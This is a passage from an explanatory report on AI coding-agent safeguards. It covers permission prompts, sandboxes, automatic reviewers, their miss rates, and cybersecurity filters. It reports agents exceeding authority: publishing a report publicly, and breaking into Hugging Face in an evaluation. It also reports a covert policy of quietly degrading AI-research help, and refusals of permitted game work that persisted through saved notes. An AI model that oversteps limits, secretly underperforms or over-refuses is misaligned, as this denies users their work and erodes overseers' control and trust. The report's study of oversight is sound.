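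The prompts seem to have changed programs more than they informed users. A developer whose customers complained about a prompt could remove its cause once for everyone, while each user had to judge every new prompt.

### Why people stop reading an agent's prompts

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked permission before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This seemed workable because most users were developers, who could understand the commands. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that people were paying less attention within weeks.

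Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts, though they may also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different design.

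In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

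Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers, who had none of their own code at risk. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the decline is what one would expect if attention wears out. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous prompt appears about once every two working weeks, after roughly 1,000 harmless approvals. A developer who catches 5% of the dangerous prompts would stop about one every 40 working weeks and approve the other 19.

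Many people stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after September 19, 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval (*full auto-approve*) in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Growing trust is one explanation for the rise. Another is that heavy users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Manual approval was also the default, so part of the rise may come from people who always wanted another setting and eventually changed it.

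Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A *turn* runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is still oversight, but users may interrupt too late if the agent can delete a folder in a second.

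Other users keep the prompts but write exceptions to them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python." One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with no restrictions. OpenClaw's standing approvals could weaken oversight in the same way if owners make them too broad. Each prompt takes only a moment, but there are so many that users remove the constraint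 themselves.

### What a sandbox allows and what it breaks

A sandbox replaces many decisions with a few limits that someone sets in advance. By default, Codex can write only in the current project's folder and cannot use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The operating system enforces these limits on commands the agent runs. A command that stays within them needs no approval. If a command tries to write elsewhere or open a network connection, the operating system blocks it, and the agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox. The limits hold even if hidden instructions in a file have deceived the model.

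Claude Code's sandbox works in much the same way, and Anthropic says it reduced permission prompts by 84%. The reduction doesn't measure safety, but the remaining prompts concern actions with wider effects and so deserve more attention. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

The other 720 included ordinary work. Suppose the furniture wholesaler hires a developer to repair the intern's upload script with a coding agent. The agent needs to download a newer spreadsheet library, but the sandbox blocks the connection. The *build*, the process of assembling the program, then fails. The sandbox also prevents the agent from testing the script against the bank's website. Under the old prompts, the developer could have approved both steps with a click.

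Trębacz and colleagues say that the actions waiting for approval were often mundane network calls or simple scripts. The waiting often made long background sessions impossible, and frustrated users switched to Full Access, which turned off the sandbox. A constraint too strict for everyday work could therefore leave people with no protection.

The developer could keep the sandbox and add the library's download site to a list of allowed addresses. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described using such lists for its own staff's use of Codex. Codex had to run in a sandbox, where it could reach approved destinations but not blocked ones, and it needed approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches used stored copies of pages instead of the live internet.

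Someone has to maintain these lists. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance," because each new capability needs its own settings and anything that requires network access weakens the isolation. A large company can assign this to a security team, but at the wholesaler it would fall to the developer who wanted the build to work. Allowing downloads also brings back some of the danger. Willison (2026) describes how a harmful package could look like a routine part of running a project's tests.

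### How automatic reviewers work

Anthropic introduced auto mode, another replacement for permission prompts, in March 2026. A second model, the *reviewer*, checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Claude Code skips review for actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and for edits to files in the project folder, which developers can normally undo because they keep earlier versions. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

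The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the action again and reasons at greater length. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor an attacker using hidden text could persuade the reviewer to approve something.

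When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public website instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do.

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent stays in its usual sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any request to act outside it. This reviewer weighs what the user asked for, the security rules and the likely effect of the action. In OpenAI's sample, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Overall, sessions stopped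 for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

### What the reviewers miss

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates, and outside researchers tested Claude Code's reviewer on harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They used tasks where the user's goal was clear but the exact limits of the permission were not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes the results. In the table, an *overeager* action is one that goes beyond what the user authorized.

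| Reviewer | Actions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, outside test | 142 overeager actions in ambiguous tasks | Missed 81.0% |
| Claude Code, outside test | 111 harmless actions in ambiguous tasks | Blocked 19.8% |
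| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Invented overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Invented prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% figure comes from so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81.0% figure comes from tasks chosen to be difficult, such as cleaning up files or canceling jobs without being told exactly which ones, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use. Part of the gap also comes from auto mode's design, which leaves edits in the project folder unchecked. An agent can sometimes edit a file to do what the reviewer would have stopped it from doing with a command.

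Anthropic found that when its reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. If a developer asks the agent to tidy up a project, the reviewer may treat the request as permission to delete work that the developer wanted to keep. OpenAI warns that its reviewer cannot monitor what happens inside the sandbox and that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. Both reviewers judge one action at a time, but OpenAI argues that agents working for long periods need checks on the full sequence of their actions.

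People did much worse than the automatic reviewer on the commands in Anthropic's study. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Real sessions provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

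Anthropic also cites a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which 0.09% of prompt injections succeeded against its newest models without the auto mode reviewer and none succeeded with it. The models themselves resisted almost all of the attacks, so the test provides little evidence about the reviewer's effect. The reviewer in Codex appears to have made more difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

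Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic itself says auto mode should not replace careful human review of changes to important systems.

### Who pays when review becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. The change reduced work for most users. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Among Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode also complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most active developers adopted it first.

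Auto mode is stricter for developers who had been skipping the prompts. It suspends their broadest exceptions, such as permission to run any Python program, because those would let commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic left these rules in developers' settings files, and the rules apply again if a developer switches to another mode. People who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers got more time and advance notice. These exemptions gave users who disliked the change little reason to fight it, but also let people who had chosen to skip every check keep doing so.

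The few developers who read every prompt have the most to lose from auto mode. Anthropic concedes that for them it is "arguably a regression," since it replaces their own judgment with software that sometimes errs. If the wholesaler's developer accepts the new default, he loses the pause in which he used to check where the payment file was going. He can return to manual approval, but only if he realizes from the notice about auto mode that he has lost that check.

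Automatic review also uses extra computing for every action it checks. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on most plans for this computing in August, but in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex customer asks whether the reviews count against paid usage and how to turn them off. Organizations also have to describe their systems to the reviewer. Anthropic advises them to list the code repositories, storage and websites they trust so that the reviewer stops blocking routine internal work. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

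So this change took something away from users, but much less than removing the agent's tools would have. Anthropic and OpenAI replaced a safeguard that people already found tiresome, and interrupted users less in return. A developer that adds a constraint where there was none can't offer that benefit.

### Restrictions on OpenAI's own agents after July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the evaluation did not use Auto-review, but when the company later ran it on records of what the agents did, it flagged many of their dangerous actions.

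OpenAI then restricted its own research systems while people were using them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It now requires stronger sandboxes for programs that run model-written code, and has added barriers meant to keep a single break-in from giving access to the internet or other internal networks. Other models monitor agents during training and testing, and staff should pause a run if they can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

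The restrictions used computing power and delayed work. Monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the newest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of the research involving Astra, then an unreleased model, was also waiting for stronger security.

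OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers adapted to new restrictions. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, and later restored it with significant restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work. On August 7, OpenAI added stricter rules for Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

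These percentages imply that total use fell by roughly 2%. If Astra-class models originally used an amount *A*, their use fell by 0.592*A*, and other models' use rose by 85% of that, or about 0.50*A*. Since this rise was 17.2% of the other models' original use, they must have started at about 2.9*A*. The total therefore fell from about 3.9*A* to 3.8*A*.

Researchers had found other uses for most of the computers within a week. The rules may still have held back more than 2% of the research, because experiments that needed Astra had to wait. OpenAI could accept that delay more easily than an agent's maker could impose one on customers, because it employed the people whose work stopped and could give them other models to work on. It also moved safety research to the new systems first, to keep delays to that work as short as possible.

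## Cybersecurity filters and unannounced rules in coding agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted their customers by adding cybersecurity filters to the coding agents that programmers already used every day. These filters rely on a *classifier*, a separate model that sorts requests and answers into categories such as harmless or dangerous. They protect other people from the user, whereas the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex mostly protect users from their own agents. The user therefore can't turn a cybersecurity filter off, and the company can't rely only on the user's account of what the work is for.

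### Requests that serve defenders and attackers alike

The developer repairing the wholesaler's upload script might ask his coding agent to look for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit, in the company's login page. Someone planning to break in might type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could be made either to repair flaws or to exploit them.

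Security specialists call this kind of knowledge *dual-use*. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find, which involves much of what a criminal does. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier processes the code and the conversation, but it cannot check who owns the login page.

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that its filter for Claude Fable 5 uses.

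| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
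| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow, although some mistaken blocks will occur |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk cybersecurity requests, even though it considers them more useful to defenders than to attackers. It calls this its "safety margin." A filter that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would let through more of the dangerous ones. A customer who reports one of these blocks as a bug may therefore be reporting intended behavior, whereas a blocked debugging request is a false positive.

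### The filter for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating for models that could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. The model succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 47% for GPT-5.2.

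OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added a filter with two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a prompt or answer concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about its risk category. OpenAI can then send the request to a weaker model, count the flag against the user's account or pass the case to a human reviewer.

According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), the weaker model was GPT-5.2. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that is less capable of hacking and may also be worse at the rest of the job. If an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI can reroute all of its requests, including those unrelated to security, until the user goes through a verification program or the restriction expires.

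Although nobody had used GPT-5.3-Codex without this filter, the filter was a late constraint on Codex, which programmers had been using with earlier models. They had reason to expect a newer model in the same product to do at least what the old one did. Rerouting reduced the loss, since it usually left them with roughly what they had been using a few weeks before.

### Programmers flagged by mistake in February

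A week after the release, a subscriber noticed that Codex was much slower in the afternoon than it had been that morning, and that it felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was producing the answers. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber reports that the rerouting came back even after verification with OpenAI.

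In another thread, posted by usefulposter, a commenter blamed a bug that had mistakenly flagged people for cyber abuse and said OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. The commenter didn't say how many people the bug affected. The subscriber's log proves that rerouting took place, but not that this bug caused it.

By late April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request, according to Vaughan. Either OpenAI had added the notice since February or the subscriber had missed it. Without a notice, the restriction looks like a fault in the model, much as OpenClaw's missing tools did in March. A programmer may spend an afternoon rewriting instructions without realizing that a different model is answering.

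Mistaken flags continued after February. Vaughan found dozens of reports on Codex's public issue tracker and says that legitimate development work often triggers the filter. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a paying customer complains that OpenAI's warning did not identify the activity that caused it. OpenAI may have a reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would help an attacker find the filter's limits. But an honest customer who doesn't know what triggered a warning cannot avoid the next one or write a useful appeal.

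### Claude Fable 5 and its larger safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted organizations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When they found one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened.

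Anthropic warned at launch that the filters were stricter than it would like. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the safety margin was much larger than in any earlier release. Some security workers found the model of little use. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a Reddit complaint from a user who was researching software security, not planning attacks, but whose every question dropped to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, and cited their complaints as a sign of the safeguards' strength.

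Another restriction in Fable 5 caused an outcry because users could not see it. Anthropic had written in the model's system card that Claude would recognize requests aimed at developing advanced language models and respond to them less effectively without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported on June 10 that the company had walked back this covert policy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its apology and its promise to make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction, which it kept.

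On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A company that had already verified its users could have kept serving some of them.

About 100 cybersecurity leaders called for the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They objected to losing the whole model, a different complaint from the one about the filter. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so they were probably more concerned about work they expected to do with it than about routines they had already built.

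The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored Fable 5 on July 1. By Anthropic's own account, blocking the technique prevents only routine defensive work, but the new classifier also flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging.

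### Published error figures

A filter's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. The two can differ greatly, and OpenAI's system card gives only the precision. On a set of difficult examples, the second stage of the filter had a precision of 37.1% for users' prompts and 24.1% for the model's answers, so most of its flags were wrong. It caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers.

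OpenAI chose these examples because they were hard. They included borderline requests and tricks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figures don't describe normal traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous activity. For its API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says only that the safeguards will affect a "small portion of traffic."

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. The remaining sessions, fewer than 5%, include justified blocks and questions about biology, so the figure can't be converted into an error rate. It also predates the stricter classifier of July. Because it averages over all customers, it is a poor guide to how often the most affected people see a switch. A security researcher may see several an hour, while someone who writes recipe websites may never see one.

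Neither OpenAI's system card nor Anthropic's accounts of Fable's cybersecurity filter give a false-positive rate for ordinary work.

### Why most flags can be wrong when attacks are rare

Even an accurate filter flags mostly legitimate work if almost all the requests it checks are legitimate. For example, a hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers. Its filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Each day it flags 90 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

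In general, let *π* be the share of requests that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks the filter catches and *f* its false-positive rate. The precision is

*rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The table keeps the 100 attacks and the 90% catch rate and changes only *f*.

| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests flagged per day | Attacks caught per day | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
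| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Even a filter that wrongly flags only one legitimate request in 10,000 is wrong about half the time when it raises an alarm.

Checking the topic first, as OpenAI does, greatly increases the share of flags that are correct. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests concern security, including all 100 attacks, and the first stage picks out exactly these. The second stage then examines only 9,900 legitimate requests along with the attacks. With the same 1% error rate, it flags 99 of the legitimate requests and the same 90 attacks, so 48% of its flags are correct.

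The remaining errors, though, all affect people doing security work. The second stage probably wrongly flags more than 1% of their legitimate requests, because those requests resemble an attacker's. If it wrongly flags 20%, it interrupts defenders 1,980 times a day to catch the same 90 attacks, and its precision falls to 4.3%.

Penalties on whole accounts also magnify small error rates. A programmer who sends 500 requests a week to a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has about a 1.4% chance of getting three or more false flags that week. If the service moves every account with three flags to a weaker model, it will downgrade about 1,400 out of 100,000 such programmers. This assumes that errors are independent, but a programmer who spends a month on a login page will probably trigger the same error repeatedly, while others trigger none.

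A filter with low precision can still be justified. With the 1% error rate across all traffic, it causes about 111 false alarms for every attack it catches. That may be acceptable if a false alarm means a slightly worse answer and an attack could shut down a hospital. It is harder to justify if some of those false alarms keep a hospital's own staff from finding the vulnerability before an attacker does.

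### What OpenAI's verified users have to provide

If a company knows who is asking, it doesn't have to judge a request by its text alone. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the same day as the filter, so that people doing legitimate security work could apply for fewer restrictions. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that applicants submitted a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model for cybersecurity.

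OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and divides it into two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, an individual needs an eligible paid plan, identity verification, the Advanced Account Security setting and at least one physical security key, a small device used to confirm logins. OpenAI does not approve anyone under 18 or offer the program in every region. Organizations apply through a separate process.

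Verified users still face some restrictions. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. OpenAI may also block or reroute a verified user's request if it seems high-risk or too ambiguous.

People now depend on the program, so changes to it can disrupt their work. Individuals who already had access had to meet the new security requirements by October 1, 2026, or lose it. OpenAI also removed some Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process, then apologized and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

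### Anthropic's three access tiers

Anthropic previously had one level of verified access. Since October 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
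| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

The tiers cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. The filters may still block approved users from doing permitted work while Anthropic refines them. Anthropic tells customers they don't need the program for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or repairing known flaws.

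The conditions suit a company with a security department better than a freelancer. An individual has to provide identification and can apply only for Defense Access. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access has to document its competence, for instance with an industry accreditation. By default, approval covers only the applicant's own systems and independent work such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. If the filter stopped the wholesaler's developer from confirming a vulnerability, he would need separate approval to do that work for a client.

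Some conditions affect software that runs unattended. Defense Access currently requires organizations to replace their API keys, which programs use as passwords, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys. A nightly security check that logs in with a long-lived key would then stop working, even if the check itself hadn't changed. If an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit for either of the two higher tiers, it loses that access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, so an administrator could interrupt everyone's work by adding one user too many.

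These rules make it harder for a criminal to steal or share approved access. They also mean that verified users, who have done the most to show good faith, can lose their tools in more ways than before the filters existed.

### A rule against recreating existing games

In late October 2026, Claude Code began refusing some work on games. Anthropic had added two sentences to the instructions that Claude Code gives the model, rather than using a classifier. It sent them from its own servers, so programmers did not have to install anything for the rule to reach them. The rule protects intellectual property, not safety, but a company could deliver a safety rule in the same way.

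Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*, reports that an X user called Chasm found the instruction under the name "tengu_heron_brook." It bars the model from recreating specific existing games, even if the user has changed names to disguise them. The instruction did not appear in Claude Code's public changelog.

The owner of Conflict Simulations LLC makes personalized digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes the owner's October 30 GitHub post. Claude Code had begun refusing this work, citing an instruction against reproducing games. Anthropic's support bot said the policy applied to all customers without exception. The owner appealed, asking Anthropic to target actual infringement and give professionals a way to verify themselves.

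The owner later added that Claude Code had kept doing the work after the rule reportedly arrived, and began refusing only when the owner asked it to check whether the rule affected these projects. The refusals then continued in new sessions on the same code. One commenter suggested that the project's saved notes or version history now contained the refusal, so each new session read and followed it.

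That explanation is unconfirmed but plausible, because an instruction in a prompt makes a refusal more likely without ensuring it. Drawing the model's attention to the rule could have been enough to cause one. If the commenter is right, some refusals could also continue even if Anthropic deleted both sentences, because the project's notes would still contain the instruction to decline. OpenClaw's "messaging" profile similarly outlasted the default that had set it.

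Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed the change on X on October 30. He said the company's usage policy already prohibited using Claude to infringe intellectual property. He added that original games, games in an established genre and games built from a developer's own designs were "meant to keep working," and invited developers to send him cases in which Claude had refused to help with their own work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that software developers nonetheless criticized the change heavily.

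One commenter on the wargame developer's report supported the rule, arguing that unless the work was for the rights holders, it was no different from any other port made by reverse engineering (working out how a finished product functions in order to copy it). A client who owns a copy of a wargame does not necessarily own the right to adapt it. The developer answered, in effect, that a rule about "games" as a category cannot distinguish piracy from commissioned work.

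Osmani's wording suggests that the rule was meant to cover work on someone else's specific game, which would include many of these commissions. If so, the developer has suffered real breakage. But if Claude stops a studio from working on its own game, that is a false positive, the kind of case Osmani asked to see.

Around the same time, other developers reported blocks that might have had a different cause. Claude Code's cybersecurity safeguards flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. Users also told Tom's Hardware that Claude Opus 5.5 was refusing to do reverse engineering. The timing may be a coincidence, but because Anthropic had not announced the game rule, people had to guess whether they had run into one new rule, two, or a model that happened to refuse.

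### Rerouting, refusal and verified access compared

The three ways of restricting security work distribute its costs differently.

| Method | What the user receives | Who bears most of the cost | Whether the user can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | An answer from a weaker model | Flagged users, in time and quality | Only if the product reports the switch and somebody reads the notice |
| Refusal | A refusal or an error | Flagged users, whose task stops | Yes, but often not which rule applied |
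| Verified access | Fewer blocks after approval | Applicants, and people who cannot qualify | The conditions are public, but the reasons for a rejection may not be |

Rerouting is usually the mildest outcome for a programmer at a keyboard. The work continues, and if there is a notice, the programmer can decide whether the weaker answer is good enough. Rerouting is riskier when the agent works unattended. Suppose the wholesaler's developer has an agent check the upload page for weaknesses every night. If a filter sends the job to a weaker model, that model may miss problems and list none in the morning report, which the treasurer will take as good news. If the job were refused instead, there would be no report, and somebody might notice. The developer could reduce the danger by including in each report the name of the model that wrote it.

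A restriction triggered by one person can also affect others. Many companies build products on OpenAI's API and serve thousands of people through one account. If such a company doesn't give each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may respond to one person's suspicious activity by suspending the whole organization's access to the model, including for customers who never asked about security. With identifiers, OpenAI can limit the suspension to that person after warnings and a human review.

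To get verified access, users must first provide documents, obtain equipment and spend time on the process, and the company needs reviewers. The company can then keep a strict filter for strangers without stopping every professional. This works poorly for people who only occasionally need such help. The wholesaler's developer might check a login page twice a year, and would probably accept a weaker answer rather than buy a security key. OpenAI also concedes that some malicious users may get through vetting.

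### The companies' reasons for acting quickly

OpenAI described its filter as a precaution. Proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate serious attacks might have come only after somebody used it for one. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed API access, which would have let people use the model automatically and at scale. But OpenAI expected other companies to release models with similar abilities soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

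Anthropic could have delayed Fable 5 until its filters were more precise. It told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first, but that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could. Anthropic estimates, in its account of Fable's biology filter, that waiting for a narrower version of that filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It had already doubled its cybersecurity safeguards staff in the month before launch.

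Customers would have had no access to Fable 5 during that delay, so most of them were better off with a broad filter than with no release. A company that starts with a strict filter can also relax it later without breaking anyone's work. This argument is weaker for the July classifier, which tightened the filter on a model people had already tried, though the export controls gave Anthropic a pressing reason to satisfy the government.

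Urgency explains the overly broad filters but not the changes that users could not see. Hiding a filter can make it harder for attackers to test its limits, but Anthropic was willing to announce each switch to Opus 4.8 even for cybersecurity, where that danger is greatest. Osmani gave a reason for the game rule but not for introducing it without notice. Anthropic already publishes the standing instructions for its chat apps and could have published these two sentences on the day it added them.

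## When to build a constraint in, and how to add one late

A developer that starts with a strict rule can usually relax it later without breaking much, but has to write it before knowing how people will use the agent. If the developer waits, it will know more, but by then people may have come to rely on what the rule would forbid.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects show up only as people deploy it and build it into economic and social routines that then make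 it hard to change.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasts to solve the problem. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its *control cost*, and treated long lead times, large units and specialized infrastructure as signs that it would be high. His examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. An agent that one office runs for itself has a low control cost, but a hosted model that thousands of businesses share has a higher one, because any change to it reaches all of them.

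Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence. Agents raise the same difficulty. The finance agent's maker doesn't know the intern's script exists, and has no contact with the customers whose bank details a hijacked agent might leak.

### Secure by default

One response is to make the safe setting the default. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from a dozen other countries argue for this in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. They call a product *secure by default* if it resists the most common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge and without the customer changing any settings. They compare such protections to the seatbelts in every new car, and say that makers cannot leave security out of the design and have it "bolted on" later.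 They also apply these principles to AI systems.

Many products come with a hardening guide, a list of settings that customers should tighten. The agencies object that many customers don't know these guides exist, while attackers can read them as lists of weaknesses. The agencies want makers to deliver the product already tightened, with a *loosening guide* that explains which settings a customer might relax and the risks of doing so. For the finance agent, the guide would explain how to allow email to outside addresses and how a criminal could exploit that.

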